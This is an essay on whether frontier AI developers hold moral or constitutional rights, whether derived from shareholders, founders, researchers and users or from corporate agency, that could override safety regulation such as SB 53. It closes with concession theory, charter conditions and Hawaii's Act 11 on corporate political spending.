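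Joo also describes a case that fits neither category. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming a military decoration, without finding that the liar had a right to lie or that anybody had an interest in hearing the lie. It treated the First Amendment as a limit on government, regardless of who benefits. A developer could therefore win a free speech case even if no particular person's right was at stake. This reasoning does not extend to moral rights, which must belong to someone.

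### Four steps from a person to a company

These accounts suggest a four-step test. Anyone who claims a derivative right for a company should name the people it derives from, name the right they hold, show that they associated in order to exercise it, and show that protecting them requires protecting the company. Blair and Pollman observe that the Court has sometimes relaxed the last requirement, extending a right to a company where doing so was merely convenient. The stricter version is better for moral purposes, because people usually keep their rights outside the company, and a right they can fully exercise without the company gives no reason to protect the company.

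*NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) passes all four tests. Alabama had demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Its members were a definite group with a right to associate, and they had joined in order to exercise that right. They could not have defended their anonymity in their own names without giving it up, so the organisation had to defend it for them.

Brandon Garrett takes a related approach in *The Constitutional Standing of Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013), which treats the issue as one of standing, meaning the entitlement to bring a case. He argues that a judge should ask whether the organisation effectively represents the individuals whose right it invokes, and should closely examine any conflict between their rights and its own.

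Frontier developers are a harder case than the NAACP. If a law forbade a developer to release a new model until an official approved it, the developer might object on behalf of its shareholders, founders, research staff or users.

### Shareholders

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), more than 200 investment products holding over $800 billion track the index, and funds that copy it may buy about $6 billion of the shares. Savers in those funds will acquire a stake in Anthropic without making any decision about AI. Pollman (2016), in *Line Drawing in Corporate Rights Determinations*, notes that funds add a layer of management between a company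 and the people who ultimately own its stock.

The company plausibly protects one right of these savers, the right to property. Buccola (2015), in *Corporate Rights and Organizational Neutrality*, imagines three people who want to make widgets, one of whom owns the machine. If she keeps it in her own name and the government seizes it, she can demand compensation. If she transfers it to a corporation that the three own together, and corporations have no right to compensation, nobody can demand it, and the three are worse off because they incorporated. By the same reasoning, a developer can demand compensation if the government seizes its data centres, on behalf of everyone whose savings helped to pay for them.

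Investors' rights do not give the developer a right to release its model. Delaying the release may lower profits, but investors have no general right to the profits that a looser law would have allowed. The delay may not even be against an index investor's financial interest, since that investor also owns shares in many other companies, which a catastrophe would damage.

A claim to speech or inquiry fails at the third step, because index investors did not associate to do either. Wright, in *Why Moral Rights of Free Speech for Business Corporations Cannot Be Justified*, compares shareholders to the members of a gym. If the gym announces that everyone should exercise for 20 minutes three times a week, people take this as the management's opinion, because each member joined to pursue their own fitness, not to issue statements together. Wright adds that people can't transfer their freedom of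 speech as they might sell a car. They can only authorise someone to speak for them within limits, as a client authorises a lawyer, and buying shares for the return authorises very little.

The Supreme Court usually answers that shareholders who dislike what the company says can use their votes. Joo shows that those votes achieve little. Candidates for the board normally run unopposed, and in most states shareholders cannot initiate a change to the company's charter. Courts also defer to directors on spending that has no evident link to the business. Delaware's Supreme Court did so when Occidental Petroleum gave $85 million to found a museum for its chief executive's art collection, named after him. Savers in an index fund have even less influence, because the fund's manager usually casts the votes and savers cannot sell one company's shares without leaving the fund.

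### Founders

Founders are easier to identify, since they are few and tend to stay. They may well have started the company to pursue a particular line of research, much as the family behind Hobby Lobby ran its shops on religious principles. Some keep control after the company goes public. Joo reports that when Facebook, now Meta, first sold shares to the public in 2012, those shares carried about 4 percent of the votes, while Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 56 percent. In such a company, one person could decide whether to release a model.

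It is hard to say which right the founder exercises. A founder's own freedom covers what they do with their own time and money, but a frontier developer runs largely on other people's. Wright quotes Justice Stevens's remark in *Citizens United* that the duties of officers and directors generally prevent them from using corporate funds for personal ends. A founder who tells investors that a release serves the business would struggle to argue in court that it is an act of self-expression. A company with a stated mission, such as a public benefit corporation, is in a better position because its investors knew about the mission when they bought. But agreeing to fund the mission does not mean they adopted the founder's message as their own.

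Blair and Pollman note that the majority in *Hobby Lobby* described corporate rights as protecting shareholders, officers and employees, but considered only the owners' beliefs. A release rule may affect other people more than it affects a developer's founders, even if the founders are its most visible members.

### Research staff

Researchers have the best claim to freedom of inquiry, because they do the research. They form a definite group at any given time, and many choose an employer for the chance to work on the largest models. People disagree about whether researchers outside universities have anything like academic freedom, but most would accept that they have some moral freedom to investigate what interests them and publish what they find.

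An employment contract, however, usually lets the company choose the projects, decide what to publish and end the work. When a developer cancels a line of research, its freedom to direct research limits its staff's freedom to conduct it. The developer can claim to protect its researchers' inquiry only where it leaves them free to inquire, so the claim would be stronger for a laboratory that lets its scientists publish than for one that keeps nearly everything secret.

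A company has even more difficulty representing its members when they disagree about safety. If managers want to release a model but a third of the research staff believe the tests show it is dangerous, a company that says a delay violates its researchers' freedom is ignoring many of them. Employees' silence is also weak evidence that they agree. In UC Davis School of Law's *Corporations, the Constitution, and the Rights of Others*, Joo observes that employees have no vote in corporate elections and that companies can fire them for disagreeing with management. Blair and Pollman recommend caution wherever interests within a company compete, partly because individuals can still exercise their own rights outside it.

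One could reply that organisations often speak for members who disagree. Wright discusses the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose board might support a racist group's right to march although few of its members do. It still seems correct to say that the ACLU supports that right. But people join the ACLU expecting its board to take positions on civil liberties, which gives the board some authority to speak for them. An engineer who signs an employment contract agrees to work on the company's models, but does not authorise its managers to represent the engineer's views on catastrophic risk.

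A right that people hold jointly also cannot be used against them. Adina Preda gives the reason in *Group rights and shared interests*, drawing on the political philosopher Peter Jones. If a group's members jointly held a right against its members, each would hold a right against themselves, which makes no sense. A developer could not invoke its researchers' rights to challenge SB 53's ban on retaliation, because the ban protects the researchers from the developer. It would need a claim of its own, such as a contractual claim to confidentiality.

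### Users

Users are not members of the company, so they cannot have associated through it, and any right it asserts for them is instrumental. If a model's answers count as information, people who want those answers lose something when the state delays a release. How much they lose depends on what else is available, and a person who must wait six months for a new model can usually keep using the old one or a competitor's.

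Users' rights give a developer weak grounds for objecting to disclosure. Blair and Pollman suggest that where the law protects corporate speech for the audience's benefit, it may require the speaker to reveal its identity and the factual basis for what it says. A developer that invoked its users' rights to avoid publishing its risk assessments would have to argue that users are better off knowing less about the product. It might have a case if publication would help attackers, but SB 53 already allows some redactions.

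American courts have not accepted that rights based on an audience are weaker. As Joo points out, the Supreme Court in *Bellotti* applied strict scrutiny based on listeners' interests alone, and it does not require a company to identify an actual listener who was harmed. A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to appeal to users' interests. The argument is less useful to the company as a moral claim, because it treats the company as a means of serving users, and the state may sometimes serve users better by regulating the company.

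### Whether many claims make a stronger one

A developer might concede that each investor, engineer or user has only a modest claim, but argue that together they have a strong one. Joseph Raz's interest theory of rights allows for something like this. He held that a group has a collective right to a public good when its members' interests together justify imposing a duty on someone, even though no single member's interest would. For example, a city might have a duty to build safe cycle paths because all its cyclists want them, even though one cyclist's wish would not create that duty.

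Preda separates two ideas in this argument. Sharing an interest might make the interest itself weightier, or it might just mean there is more of the same interest to satisfy. She rejects the first idea by comparing shared interests to an orchestra playing a single note together, which produces the same note, only louder. The second is plausible, since numbers do seem to affect what people owe one another, but she doubts that it yields a right. It derives a duty from the total benefit, whereas on Raz's own theory a right comes before the duty and explains it.

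The cyclists also want the city to spend money on them, while a liberty right mainly requires the state to leave someone alone. A single researcher's interest in publishing a paper may be enough to justify that, in which case adding other people's interests changes little. When one person's interest is too weak, as with a user who would like a slightly better coding assistant, adding others means counting the people on both sides. If a million users' mild interest in a release counts against a safety rule, then everyone else's interest in not dying in a catastrophe counts in its favor, and those people are more numerous and have more at stake. The developer would then be relying on a comparison of harms and benefits, and would have given up the special protection a right is meant to provide.

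### Whether a company can have more than its members had

Buccola argues that most of the Supreme Court's decisions follow a principle of organisational neutrality, under which incorporating should neither enlarge nor shrink the rights that people have together. In his example, three widget makers have three votes between them. Letting their corporation vote would give them a fourth, which explains why companies cannot vote even though they can demand compensation for a seized machine.

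For a derivative right, this ceiling also seems morally correct. Buccola defends neutrality mainly on grounds of economic efficiency, but a simpler reason is that a right derived entirely from a company's members cannot include anything that none of them had. If the state may forbid any individual to publish a model that gives expert help with nerve agents, it may also forbid a company of a thousand engineers to publish it. The company can do far more than any one of them because it combines their labour, but that does not strengthen its claim. The company's right may well be narrower than theirs, since they authorised it to act for them only for certain purposes.

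Neutrality also gives companies some protection. A law that restricted a corporation but exempted a partnership doing identical work would need a justification. SB 53 sets its thresholds by computing power and revenue, regardless of the developer's legal form.

### Research that only large organisations can do

The best reply to these doubts concerns the fourth step. Critics say that individuals keep their rights outside the company, but a researcher cannot study the behaviour of the most capable models at home, because a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations takes specialised chips, a great deal of money and a large team. If the state could restrict the company at will because only individuals have rights, researchers would have a freedom that they could never use.

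The law already accepts this reasoning for searches. Shapiro and McCarthy argue in First Things' *Shapiro and McCarthy on Citizens United* (2011) that if companies had no protection of their own, police could storm their offices and take whatever they wanted, which would impair the rights of their owners and managers. Owners and managers cannot avoid the problem by keeping the company's papers at home.

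A rule addressed only to a company can restrict the freedom of the people in it, and the state owes them a reason for the restriction. For example, researchers have a complaint against the state if it turns away funders who are willing to support their work. A critic might object that freedom of inquiry is not a right to expensive equipment, such as a particle accelerator. But these researchers are objecting to state interference, not asking the state for equipment, and researchers whom nobody will fund have no such complaint.

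This argument gives a company only the rights that a hypothetical individual rich enough to train a frontier model alone would have, and the state could regulate that individual too. The scale that makes researchers depend on large organisations is also part of what makes their models potentially dangerous, so being one of the few companies able to do the work is no reason to be exempt from safety rules.

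Rules also differ in how much they restrict the individual's freedom. A duty to report incidents lets researchers continue nearly all their work. A ban on releasing one model stops the public from using it, but its makers can still study it and, if the ban allows, publish what they learn. A ban on all training above a certain size would close a field of research to everyone, and here the argument from dependence is strong. Even then, the researchers could often challenge the rule themselves, unlike the NAACP's members, who would have had to reveal their names to do so. A company that sues on the researchers' behalf contributes money and lawyers, which they may need, but the freedom it defends still belongs to them.

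## Whether a company that can be blamed can also hold rights

A developer could claim a right of its own, independent of its researchers' or users' rights, by appealing to the way people blame companies for disasters. If a newly released model helped someone build a weapon, many people would blame the company as well as the managers who approved the release. Blaming the company seems to presuppose that it understands what it is doing and could have acted differently. The developer could then argue that anything with those abilities can also be wronged, including by unjustified restrictions on its freedom.

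### How a company can make a judgment of its own

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that companies are moral persons because they have an internal decision structure. The structure consists of an organisation chart showing who decides what, and policies that let people recognise a decision as the company's. In his example, three executives decide whether Gulf Oil will join a uranium cartel. If they decide to join by following the company's procedures and policies, Gulf Oil joins for its own reasons, whatever the executives' private reasons are. Course notes from Youngstown State University summarise John Danley's objection that the official structure doesn't reflect how companies really decide. For example, a release committee might approve a model only because the chief executive had already promised it to customers.

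Christian List and Philip Pettit made a more precise case in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, using a voting problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the rules of a developer's three-member release board require release if the evaluation is sound and the safeguards hold, and forbid it otherwise.

| | The evaluation is sound | The safeguards hold | Release the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
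| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board adopted the majority view on every question, its positions would be inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. It would refuse to release the model while holding that the model met both conditions, so it could not tell the engineers what to fix.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no voting procedure can meet all four of these requirements: accept any combination of consistent individual views, count members equally, settle every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always reach a complete and consistent set of judgments. The board therefore has to give up at least one of them. It could vote on the two conditions and accept whatever follows, but then it releases the model against the wishes of two of its three members. It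 could vote only on release, but then it has no agreed reasons to apply to the next model. Or it could take a trial vote, notice the conflict and reopen one of the conditions.

The board can even disagree with all of its members. Suppose release also requires secure model weights, and each member doubts a different one of the three conditions. Each condition passes two to one, so a board that votes on conditions must release a model that all three members want to hold back. This would be a reckless way to decide on releases, but it shows that an organisation's judgment can differ from that of everyone in it.

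List and Pettit treat a group as an agent when it forms attitudes that are coherent over time and acts on them. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, distinguishes two tests for this. A functionalist asks whether the organisation's internal mechanisms function as beliefs and desires do in a person, for example by ruling out contradictions. An interpretivist asks whether attributing beliefs and aims to the organisation helps outsiders explain and predict its behaviour. Many companies pass both tests.

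List and Pettit add three conditions for blame. The agent must face a choice that could be right or wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and have enough control to choose between them. Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* that blaming a company need not duplicate blaming its members, because they may have excuses the company lacks. At an AI developer, for example, the evaluators might have run every test they were assigned, and the board might have reasonably relied on their report. If nobody had the job of checking whether the tests covered the real danger, each person has some excuse, but the company could have assigned that job to someone.

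### From blame to rights

The argument from blame to rights has three premises:

1. Companies are morally responsible for some of what they do.
2. Only moral agents, which can recognise moral reasons and act on them, are morally responsible for anything.
3. All moral agents hold moral rights.

If the premises are true, companies hold moral rights. This doesn't establish which rights they hold, so a developer would need a further argument to show that it has a right to release its models.

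John Hasnas, a critic of corporate responsibility, uses similar reasoning to show what its defenders may have to accept. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* argues that if companies have the autonomy, judgment and self-control that Pettit attributes to them, they meet the requirements for the vote. In *Corporations and Voting*, Hasnas (2018) explains that he relies on John Rawls's principle that those subject to the law should have the vote, not on the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

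Frank Hindriks calls a similar difficulty the corporate autonomy problem. A company autonomous enough to deserve blame seems entitled, in principle, to the rights of an autonomous person, including rights to life and against enslavement. Yet shareholders own companies, sell them and sometimes dissolve them, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the company. Practical objections explain only part of this difference between companies and people. Giving companies a vote would in effect give their members extra votes, which is a good reason to deny it even if companies have moral standing, but this does not explain why closing a subsidiary is so unlike killing someone.

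Hasnas (2017), in *Does Corporate Moral Agency Entail Corporate Freedom of Speech?*, applies the question to *Citizens United*. Critics of that decision often say that companies have no viewpoints of their own, which is hard to reconcile with the view that companies make moral judgments for which they deserve blame. A critic who thinks companies deserve such blame needs another reason to deny them freedom of speech.

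### Whether companies are morally responsible

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Manuel Velasquez (2003) rejects the first premise. He argues that a core argument for treating the company as a separate agent rests on a mistake about wholes and parts. A crowd can block a street that none of its members could block alone, but nobody infers that the crowd is an additional agent. Similarly, a difference between a board's judgment and its members' judgments does not by itself show that the board has a mind. Velasquez adds that when people speak of a company's intentions, they attribute only "as-if" intentionality to it, as when someone says that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer.

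This is a good reply to the example of a board that mechanically adds up votes. It is less clearly right about a board that notices a contradiction and revises its position, since that looks more like reasoning. Velasquez could answer that the members do the noticing. A functionalist would agree but say that the members' work is how the board reasons. The two sides disagree about what an intention is, so more examples of boards are unlikely to settle the question.

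Hasnas (2012) focuses on consequences instead, concluding that attributing moral responsibility to companies is ethically acceptable only when it has no practical significance. Punishing a company hurts shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong, and civil damages and regulation can compensate victims and deter carelessness without a finding of guilt. This may be a good case against corporate punishment, but it does little to undermine the first premise because, as Collins points out, an agent can deserve blame even when blaming it would do more harm than good.

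The second premise is also open to doubt, because it may be possible to hold a company responsible without treating it as a full moral agent. *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* (Sepinwall 2015) discusses Larry May's view that a company can be at fault for an employee's wrong when other employees neglected their duty to set up safeguards against it. He thinks the company then deserves moral criticism, although its agency is much more limited than a person's. An article in INSEAD Knowledge adds that deterrence could justify prosecuting companies even if they are not persons, and calls the debate about corporate personhood a "red herring".

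A penalty under SB 53 gives a developer a reason to follow its published framework, whether or not the company can understand moral reasons. A legislature can therefore fine companies without conceding that they have rights.

### Whether every moral agent has rights

Most philosophers who think companies are moral agents reject the third premise. Thomas Donaldson, for example, argued in the early 1980s that companies bear responsibility because they are moral agents, but lack many of a person's rights because they are not moral persons.

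Sepinwall thinks this position is unstable, whichever theory of rights one holds. If rights protect choice, moral agents qualify for them, because the abilities that make an agent responsible include the ability to choose. If rights protect interests, a company qualifies only if it has interests that matter for its own sake. Joel Feinberg thought that only conscious beings have such interests, which would exclude companies. But Sepinwall argues that moral agency requires consciousness too, since an agent deserves blame only if it can recognise its past acts as its own, so companies would not be responsible either.

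Someone can escape this dilemma by holding that rights require consciousness but responsibility does not. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that firms can have moral obligations in Immanuel Kant's sense without being conscious. In an earlier article that Collins quotes, Hess denies that firms have rights of their own, because respecting someone's property or listening to their views would not really matter if they could never feel hunger or humiliation. This position is coherent but awkward for a strict Kantian, because Kantians usually base rights on autonomy, which companies have on this account. Collins notes that philosophers have tended to treat this as a reason to reject the Kantian view of rights rather than to give companies rights.

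Collins thinks that an agent must be able to feel remorse to be fit for blame. She argues that present-day machines cannot feel it, even though they can meet List and Pettit's three conditions, but that a company can feel it through its members. When an employee, acting in their role and taking up the company's point of view, feels that "we did wrong", Collins attributes the feeling to the company. She extends the account to other emotions. If a university falls in the international rankings and its culture requires staff to care about this, a lecturer may feel humiliated as a member of the university while privately not caring. Collins concludes that the humiliation belongs to the university, which may therefore have a right against public shaming.

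One could object that only the lecturer feels anything. Collins replies that the experience is bad for the lecturer only as part of the university. But an engineer who is ashamed of their employer still feels ashamed after work, and it is hard to see why this makes the company worse off but not the engineer. Even if Collins is right, she allows companies only a limited range of such rights, which depend on people's attitudes and actions. A right against being shamed does not include a right to train or sell a model.

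Kenneth Silver goes further. He considers several accounts of what makes something worthy of moral concern and argues that anyone who accepts corporate agency should think companies satisfy all of them. He also thinks humans are badly placed to judge whether companies are conscious. Even if that is true, it would be strange to let uncertainty about a company's experiences count for much against a rule protecting people, who certainly have experiences.

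*Zombies Incorporated* reverses the argument. It starts from the claim that ordinary agents are owed a kind of moral concern that corporate agents are not, and uses this to test the limits of theories of corporate agency. If companies are agents of an unusual kind, the third premise may be true of people but not of companies. Wright makes a related point, drawing on Adina Preda's argument that a group with a thin form of agency can meet the conceptual requirements for holding rights. Preda warns that this does not show that any such group actually has rights.

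### Rights that depend on people's interests

List and Pettit think that companies are responsible agents but should have only the rights that serve individuals. They hold that something is good only if it is good for individual humans or other sentient beings. *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) describes their conclusion that the law ought to give group agents rights and responsibilities, but more limited rights than individuals have.

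List and Pettit argue that because individuals create and organise companies, individuals' reasoning should decide whether companies have equal rights. Collins points out that parents also create and organise their children, but this does not give parents the authority to decide whether children have rights. The better reason for List and Pettit's view is their working assumption that companies are not sentient.

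*Group Agents and Moral Status* (Lovett and Riedener, 2021) distinguishes obligations to something from obligations that merely concern it. A person may have obligations concerning a hat, but owes the hat nothing. Organisations seem different, because people can owe it to a charity to keep a promise, or owe a university gratitude. Yet organisations lack other claims that people have, such as a claim to vote. Lovett and Riedener illustrate this with an imagined letter from Goldman Sachs to an electoral commissioner, demanding the vote as the "final frontier of political equality".

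They explain this mixture through individuals' interest in taking part in successful group agency. They argue that respecting this interest requires treating organisations as if they had a moral status of their own. The resulting right resembles a derivative one, since people's interests justify the obligation, but others still owe that obligation to the organisation. For example, if a state promised developers six months to prepare for a new reporting rule and then fined one of them after three, it would plausibly wrong the company.

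People's interest in working together successfully gives the state a reason to let them form companies and to deal honestly with those companies. A right to release a model is harder to support on this basis, because the same interest gives the state much less reason to exempt any particular project from regulation, especially one that endangers people outside the company.

### How people see companies' minds

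If blame and rights go together, one might expect people who see a company as an agent also to think they could wrong it. Experiments partly support this idea. Scientific American reports that people readily say a company "intends" to release a product or "believes" that its profits will rise, but they reject sentences in which it experiences great joy.

People also distinguish a group's attitudes from its members'. Participants in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* did so in a scenario that resembles the discursive dilemma. As SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes it, half of a planning committee preferred one kind of music and half another, so the committee chose a third.

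Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan studied how people's perceptions of companies affect the rights they would give them. Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* describes five studies with thousands of online participants. Klementoninvesting's *Corporations are ants not people* reports that in one of them, 800 volunteers rated companies, nonprofits, animals and humans on questions such as how far each could think, feel, wrong others or be wronged. On a scale where a rock scored 0 and an adult human 100, the average company scored about the same as an ant. Johnson & Johnson scored close to a shark, while Pfizer was nearer to a houseplant.

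Other studies in the series tested whether these perceptions could change. Almost 600 participants read mission statements, and they saw a company as more like a person when its statement emphasised deep thought and creativity than when it emphasised algorithms and automation. In another study, participants had to argue for or against the claim that companies have minds. Those who argued for it were willing to grant companies more than one additional right on average. Arguing that companies behave morally had a weaker effect. When the researchers repeated the exercise with ants, arguing for the ants' mental and moral qualities also increased support for granting them legal personhood.

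So people link minds with rights, roughly as the third premise does. But a belief that shifts after a short writing exercise is poor evidence of what companies are like, particularly when the same exercise also shifts beliefs about ants.

A company's stated purpose also affects how much moral standing people think it has. Quintelier (2022), in *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too*, ran five experiments comparing firms that put profit first with firms that tried to serve everyone affected by their business. In the first, each participant read one of two descriptions of a grocery chain. In one, the chain sought profit by switching to whichever supplier was cheapest and replacing workers who lacked new skills. In the other, it kept its suppliers and trained its staff. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the first experiment had 82 participants and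 the second had 89. Across the five experiments, people attributed more feelings, and therefore more moral standing, to the firms that served others. A public benefit corporation might well gain sympathy in the same way, although its official purpose does not make it more conscious than its competitors.

People also seem to give companies more responsibility than they give AI systems. In a preregistered study, 975 participants rated 26 entities (Sentience Institute, 2025). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that participants rated Tesla's self-driving car highest in moral agency among the AI systems, similar to a chimpanzee but below a corporation. After an accident involving a model, people may therefore be more inclined to blame the developer than the model.

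*The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* found that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its individual members. If the same is true of AI developers, seeing the company as an agent that thinks and decides could draw attention away from the executives who approved a release and the researchers who opposed it.

### A right to a fair hearing

Moral responsibility may give a company a right to answer accusations, even if it does not give the company a right to do business as it likes. An accuser could be wrong about whether a company meets List and Pettit's conditions for blame. A developer might be able to show that it had no access to evidence of a danger, or that a customer had removed its safeguards and it had no control over what followed. If the state intends to condemn a company, it should tell the company what it is accused of and let it respond. The punishment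 should also be proportionate to the wrong.

These protections don't require the company to have feelings. A mistaken fine costs shareholders money and may lead to employees losing their jobs, and the public gains nothing from punishing the wrong company. Someone who doubts that companies have minds could therefore still support giving them a fair hearing, both to reach an accurate verdict and to protect the people a mistaken fine would hurt. American law fits this approach fairly well. It gives companies due process, and lawyers debate whether the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines protects them, but there has been much less discussion of whether a company could suffer cruel and unusual punishment.

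Under the control condition, the state can fairly blame a company only for what it was free to choose. A developer might argue that respecting it as a responsible agent therefore requires leaving the choice to it, but this does not follow, because responsibility is compatible with extensive regulation. A pharmacist answers for mistakes in filling prescriptions even though the law decides which drugs require a prescription. The control condition means that the state should not blame a developer for a decision the state made for it, such as a security measure that a regulator ordered and that later failed.

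The right to a fair hearing is therefore most useful against penalties. If California accused a developer of breaking the developer's own safety framework, the developer could demand a chance to show it had complied. A rule that delayed every release until an outside evaluator had tested the model would involve no accusation. A developer could still ask for a fair procedure if the evaluator made a mistake about its model, but the fact that it can be blamed would give it no grounds to object to the delay itself.

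## Corporations as creations of the state, and the limits on charter conditions

On the concession theory, a corporation exists by grant of the state, which may therefore set the terms of its existence. Those terms go into its charter, the founding legal document that defines its purposes and powers. If the theory is right, a state could write safety rules into the charters of AI developers, for example by withholding the power to release a model that no outsider has tested. A developer could hardly complain that such a rule took away a liberty, because the state never granted it that power. The state could make this argument without deciding whether the company has judgments of its own or represents anyone.

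### From special charters to a filing fee

The classic statement of concession theory comes from *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature rewrote the college's royal charter, enlarging the board from 12 trustees to 21 and letting the governor and his council fill the new seats. The old trustees sued and won. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being" with only the properties that its charter confers, expressly or as incidental to its existence. But he also held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair, so a state could decide what to grant but could not change the grant on its own afterwards.

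Justice Joseph Story suggested in a separate opinion that a legislature could avoid this by reserving the power to amend a charter when granting it. States soon did so, and *States' Rights Against Corporate Rights* (Buccola, 2016) concludes that *Dartmouth College* did not have much practical effect for long. A company that incorporates today generally accepts that the state may later change the terms of its charter.

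In the first decades after American independence, legislatures usually created each corporation, such as a bank or a toll bridge company, by a separate act that defined its business narrowly. Courts enforced these limits through the ultra vires rule (Latin for "beyond the powers"), under which anything a corporation did outside its charter had no legal effect. In the best-known example, a British case from 1875, the House of Lords held that a company formed to make railway carriages was not bound by its contract to finance a railway in Belgium, even if every shareholder approved.

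Special charters encouraged favouritism, because founders needed political connections in the legislature to get one. During the nineteenth century, states replaced them with general incorporation laws, under which anyone who files the right papers and pays a fee receives a charter. These laws now let a corporation pursue almost any lawful business, so the ultra vires rule rarely matters.

Buccola argues that states stopped limiting corporate powers for political reasons and never lost the authority to limit them. A corporation can resist a regulation only if it has both the right and the power to act, and its power comes from its charter. He cites a Delaware statute that denies corporations formed after 18 April 1945 the power to issue honorary degrees without special approval. A member of the du Pont family could probably give an honorary degree to whomever she liked, but the DuPont company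 could not. The example proves less than he suggests, since a court might uphold the same rule as an ordinary protection against sham universities. It does show that states still withhold particular powers from their corporations without anyone objecting.

### A grant or a registration

On the contractual view, incorporation only registers a private agreement. The historian Robert Hessen defended this position in 1979, arguing that the state no more creates a corporation by registering it than a registrar creates a child by recording its birth. Economists had already begun to describe the firm as a "nexus of contracts" among investors, managers, workers and lenders. If a corporation is only a set of agreements, the state has no more authority over it than over any other agreement.

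The contractual view accurately describes the registration paperwork. In *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*, Hawaii's director of commerce, Nadine Ando (2026), told legislators that the office that registers companies has "purely ministerial" duties. The office files an organisation's documents if they meet the statutory requirements and the organisation pays the fee. It has no authority over what the organisation does afterwards.

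But registration also affects people who have no contract with the company. If a shareholder in an AI developer goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the company's servers. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman pointed out in 2000 that founders could hardly arrange this by contract, because they would need a waiver from every creditor of every investor. Limited liability, which caps what shareholders can lose, similarly binds accident victims who never agreed to it.

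The political theorist David Ciepley builds a modern concession theory on such facts. In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), he argues that government gives corporations both their separate legal personality and the authority of their boards. He calls them "franchise governments", which are privately financed but exercise powers that private agreement could not create. The law professor Stefan Padfield argues in *Rehabilitating Concession Theory* (2014) that scholars were too quick to declare the theory dead. Both hold that corporate charters still come from the state, even though they are now easy to get.

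Ciepley is right that a corporation is more than a contract, but concession theory needs a further argument to show that the state may set any terms it likes for the things it creates. The law also creates civil marriage and patents, yet few people would conclude that a state may forbid married couples to criticise the governor or that Congress may reserve patents for members of one party.

### Why the power to refuse does not justify every condition

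That argument usually starts from the state's power to refuse a charter. Founders who receive a conditional charter are better off than founders who receive no charter, so they seem to have no complaint. Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned this way as a Massachusetts judge in 1892, when he rejected the claim of a policeman dismissed for political activity. Holmes wrote that the man might have a right to talk politics, but he had no right to be a policeman.

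American courts have since qualified this reasoning with the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which sometimes bars government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit it could have withheld. In *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), California barred a trucking firm that carried fruit for one group of growers from the public roads unless it took on the duties of a carrier open to everyone. The Supreme Court struck down the condition, fearing that a state could otherwise make people give up all their constitutional rights. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), it held that a public college in Texas could not refuse to renew a teacher's contract because he had criticised its regents, even though he had no right to the job.

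The doctrine permits some conditions. In 1983 the Court let Congress deny tax-deductible donations to charities that lobby heavily, because Congress need not subsidise lobbying. But in 2013 it held that Congress could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that Congress may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. Lawyers disagree about where to draw this line, and charter conditions are especially hard to classify because a charter covers everything a company does.

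General incorporation also weakens the premise that the state could refuse a charter. A state that charters every applicant who files the right paperwork would need a reason to turn away an AI developer, unless it stopped chartering companies altogether. The developer can therefore reasonably compare a conditional charter with the charter everyone else receives, rather than with no charter.

Cases about building permits offer a better test. In *Nollan* (1987), the California Coastal Commission told a couple that they could build a larger house only if they let the public walk across their beachfront. The Supreme Court required a connection between such a condition and the harm the building would do, and in 1994 it added that the two must be roughly proportionate. These rulings protect property and do not govern charters, but their reasoning works well as a moral test for charter conditions.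 The corporate form lets thousands of strangers pool billions of dollars for a training run while limiting what each can lose. Providing those benefits gives the state good reason to ask for precautions against the project's dangers, but no reason to stop the company from criticising AI legislation.

### The attempt to withhold political spending

Two states are now testing the limits of concession theory. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, designed a way to keep corporate money out of elections without overturning *Citizens United*, which protects that spending. In *Testimony Presented Before the Minnesota House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee* (2026), Moore says the Supreme Court has decided that corporations have a right to spend on politics, but nobody has asked it whether states must give them the power to spend. If a state withholds that power,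 he argues, the right has nothing to protect. He also relies on *Charles River Bridge* (1837), in which the Court held that any ambiguity in a charter counts against the company.

Hawaii adopted the plan first, in Act 11, which Governor Josh Green signed on 14 May 2026. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) describes incorporation as a privilege that the state may withdraw at any time. State law had given a corporation "the same powers as an individual" to carry out its business. From 1 July 2027, those powers will exclude spending money, or anything else of value, to support or oppose candidates and ballot measures. Any such spending will be void and subject to penalties. The Act covers partnerships and nonprofits as well as business corporations, and exempts genuine news and commentary.

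The theory fits partnerships less well than corporations. Two people can form a general partnership just by agreeing to run a business together, without filing anything, so it is hard to describe the partnership as a creation of the state.

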